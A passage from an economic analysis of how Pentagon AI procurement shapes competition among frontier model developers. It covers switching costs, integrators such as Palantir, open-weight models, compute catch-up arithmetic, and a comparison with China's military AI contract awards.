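Suppose *R* is $300 million, *m* is 44% (PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin) and *F* is $25 million. If the companies share the sales equally, the market can support only five. Eight might still take part in the hope of larger orders, but a start-up could run out of money while waiting for them.

A developer can avoid some of these costs by using another company's approved systems. Claude, for instance, reached secret networks in 2024 through Palantir, a military software company, and Amazon's cloud. This makes entry quicker but gives the intermediaries a good deal of power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract since 2022, and all four are among the eight companies of May 2026. Google and Microsoft, which are likely to host other developers' models, also develop their own.

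Palantir's position may be even stronger. It supplies the Maven targeting software, which connects military data, maps and AI models. Officers who have learned to use it do not want to learn new software whenever a better model appears, so the Pentagon can replace the model more easily than it can replace Palantir. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. The ceiling averages $1 billion a year, ten times the average for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, though the Army may spend far less.

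The Pentagon favoured such integrators in the VHSIC programme too. Slomovic reports that it preferred to give contracts to companies that built military electronic systems, because they seemed more likely than chip makers to put the new chips into weapons.

Officials can also remove a supplier for reasons other than quality. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, if it stands, makes that easier. A large company can accept this risk as a normal part of business, but a start-up with one important customer might agree to almost any terms. Investors may also hesitate to fund it, since one decision in Washington could eliminate most of its sales.

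### What keeps the market open

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best evidence so far that the department can switch AI models. The Pentagon took roughly seven months to move about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. That is quick compared with replacing a chip in a missile, but slow for AI, where a developer may release two or three models in that time.

The cost of changing sets a limit on what an existing supplier can charge. If moving to an equally good rival costs *w* and the next contract lasts *T* years, then

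largest extra price per year = *w* / *T*.

If switching suppliers costs the Pentagon $20 million and the contract lasts two years, the current supplier can charge up to $10 million a year more than its rival. Standard software interfaces and ready-made tests would lower the switching cost, *w*, and so save the Pentagon money even when it stays with the same supplier.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would come closest to the old second-source rule. Several companies could run identical copies, and none could withdraw the model. The Pentagon could also adapt it if it had the engineers. But no one can learn how to train the next version from the weights alone, so the military would still depend on the original developer, or another one, for improvements.

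Reflection is the clearest example of a newcomer that might benefit. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, at first to build AI agents that write software. It turned to open-weight frontier models only around the time it raised its $2 billion in 2025, and had not yet released one. The Pentagon has therefore been willing to deal with a company with a short record, as it was with Fairchild. But Fairchild needed only a few million dollars to compete, while Reflection's investors had committed far more than any single Pentagon AI agreement was likely to pay.

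Government-owned computers could help new entrants more than another small contract would. If the Pentagon built the data centres in its still unfunded AI Arsenal plan, a developer could install a model there without paying for its own secure site. Officials could also run rival models side by side on the same machines. But officials would decide who got computing time, and a well-connected company might get more of it than a company with a better model.

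### Who wins China's military AI contracts

China's military also buys from both established and newer companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of the military's AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 had won at least two contracts.

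State-owned defence groups and research institutes, notably the electronics conglomerate CETC, won the most contracts in China's military market. But about three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The market is thus more open to newer firms than its reputation suggests.

The notices do not show how much of the money newer firms receive. An order for a few cameras and an order for a command system each count as one award, so many small companies could together earn less than one state-owned group. The study covers only public notices, and the most advanced projects are probably secret. "AI-related" includes far more than frontier models, and a company that reports no state ownership may still have investors with ties to the government.

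These limits make it hard to say whether China or the United States is more open to new suppliers. Newer defence technology companies receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, but that figure measures money rather than the number of winners, so a fair comparison would need the value of the Chinese contracts.

### Could military purchases change who leads?

At their present size, the Pentagon's purchases mostly determine which companies serve the military. Anthropic still grew quickly after losing its place on the classified networks. Reflection now has a place on them, but an agreement alone does not give it the computers to train a leading model.

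A rough calculation suggests how much money would be enough. Suppose that a developer's position depends only on its compute, and that every developer's compute doubles each year. To move forward by *L* years, a company needs extra compute equal to

2^*L* − 1

times what it already has.

If compute doubles every year, a company six months behind the leader would need to spend 41% more on compute to catch up. For a company that spends $39 billion a year, as Anthropic does at its third-quarter rate, that is about $16 billion more a year. A smaller company that spends $5 billion a year and is two years behind would need to quadruple its spending, adding $15 billion a year. Each increase is at least 150 times the average yearly ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. If compute grew fourfold a year, the larger company would need an extra $39 billion a year and the smaller one an extra $75 billion.

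The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request for AI infrastructure would be large enough under the first assumption, but only if Congress approved that amount every year and about a third of it went to one developer. If the Pentagon instead divided the money equally among eight companies, each would get $5.75 billion, which would move the $39 billion company forward by about two months and the $5 billion company by thirteen. This would help smaller developers catch up without choosing a new leader.

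A shortage of processors would strengthen these effects. An order that takes chips from other customers does little to speed up AI as a whole, but it helps the company that receives the chips and holds back its competitors. A government programme could therefore change which company leads while barely affecting how fast the technology improves.

Success depends on more than compute. The tube makers spent more than twice as much on research per dollar of sales as their new competitors and still lost ground. A developer with poor management or few good researchers could waste $15 billion a year, and a smaller one with a better method might need much less.

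The Pentagon can already affect who leads in markets where it is the main customer, such as software for directing groups of drones. A $100 million order there could pay for most of a young company's growth, as the Minuteman order helped pay for Fairchild's. The government could affect who leads among general-purpose developers more by threatening their other sales, as Hegseth did with Anthropic, than by buying from them.
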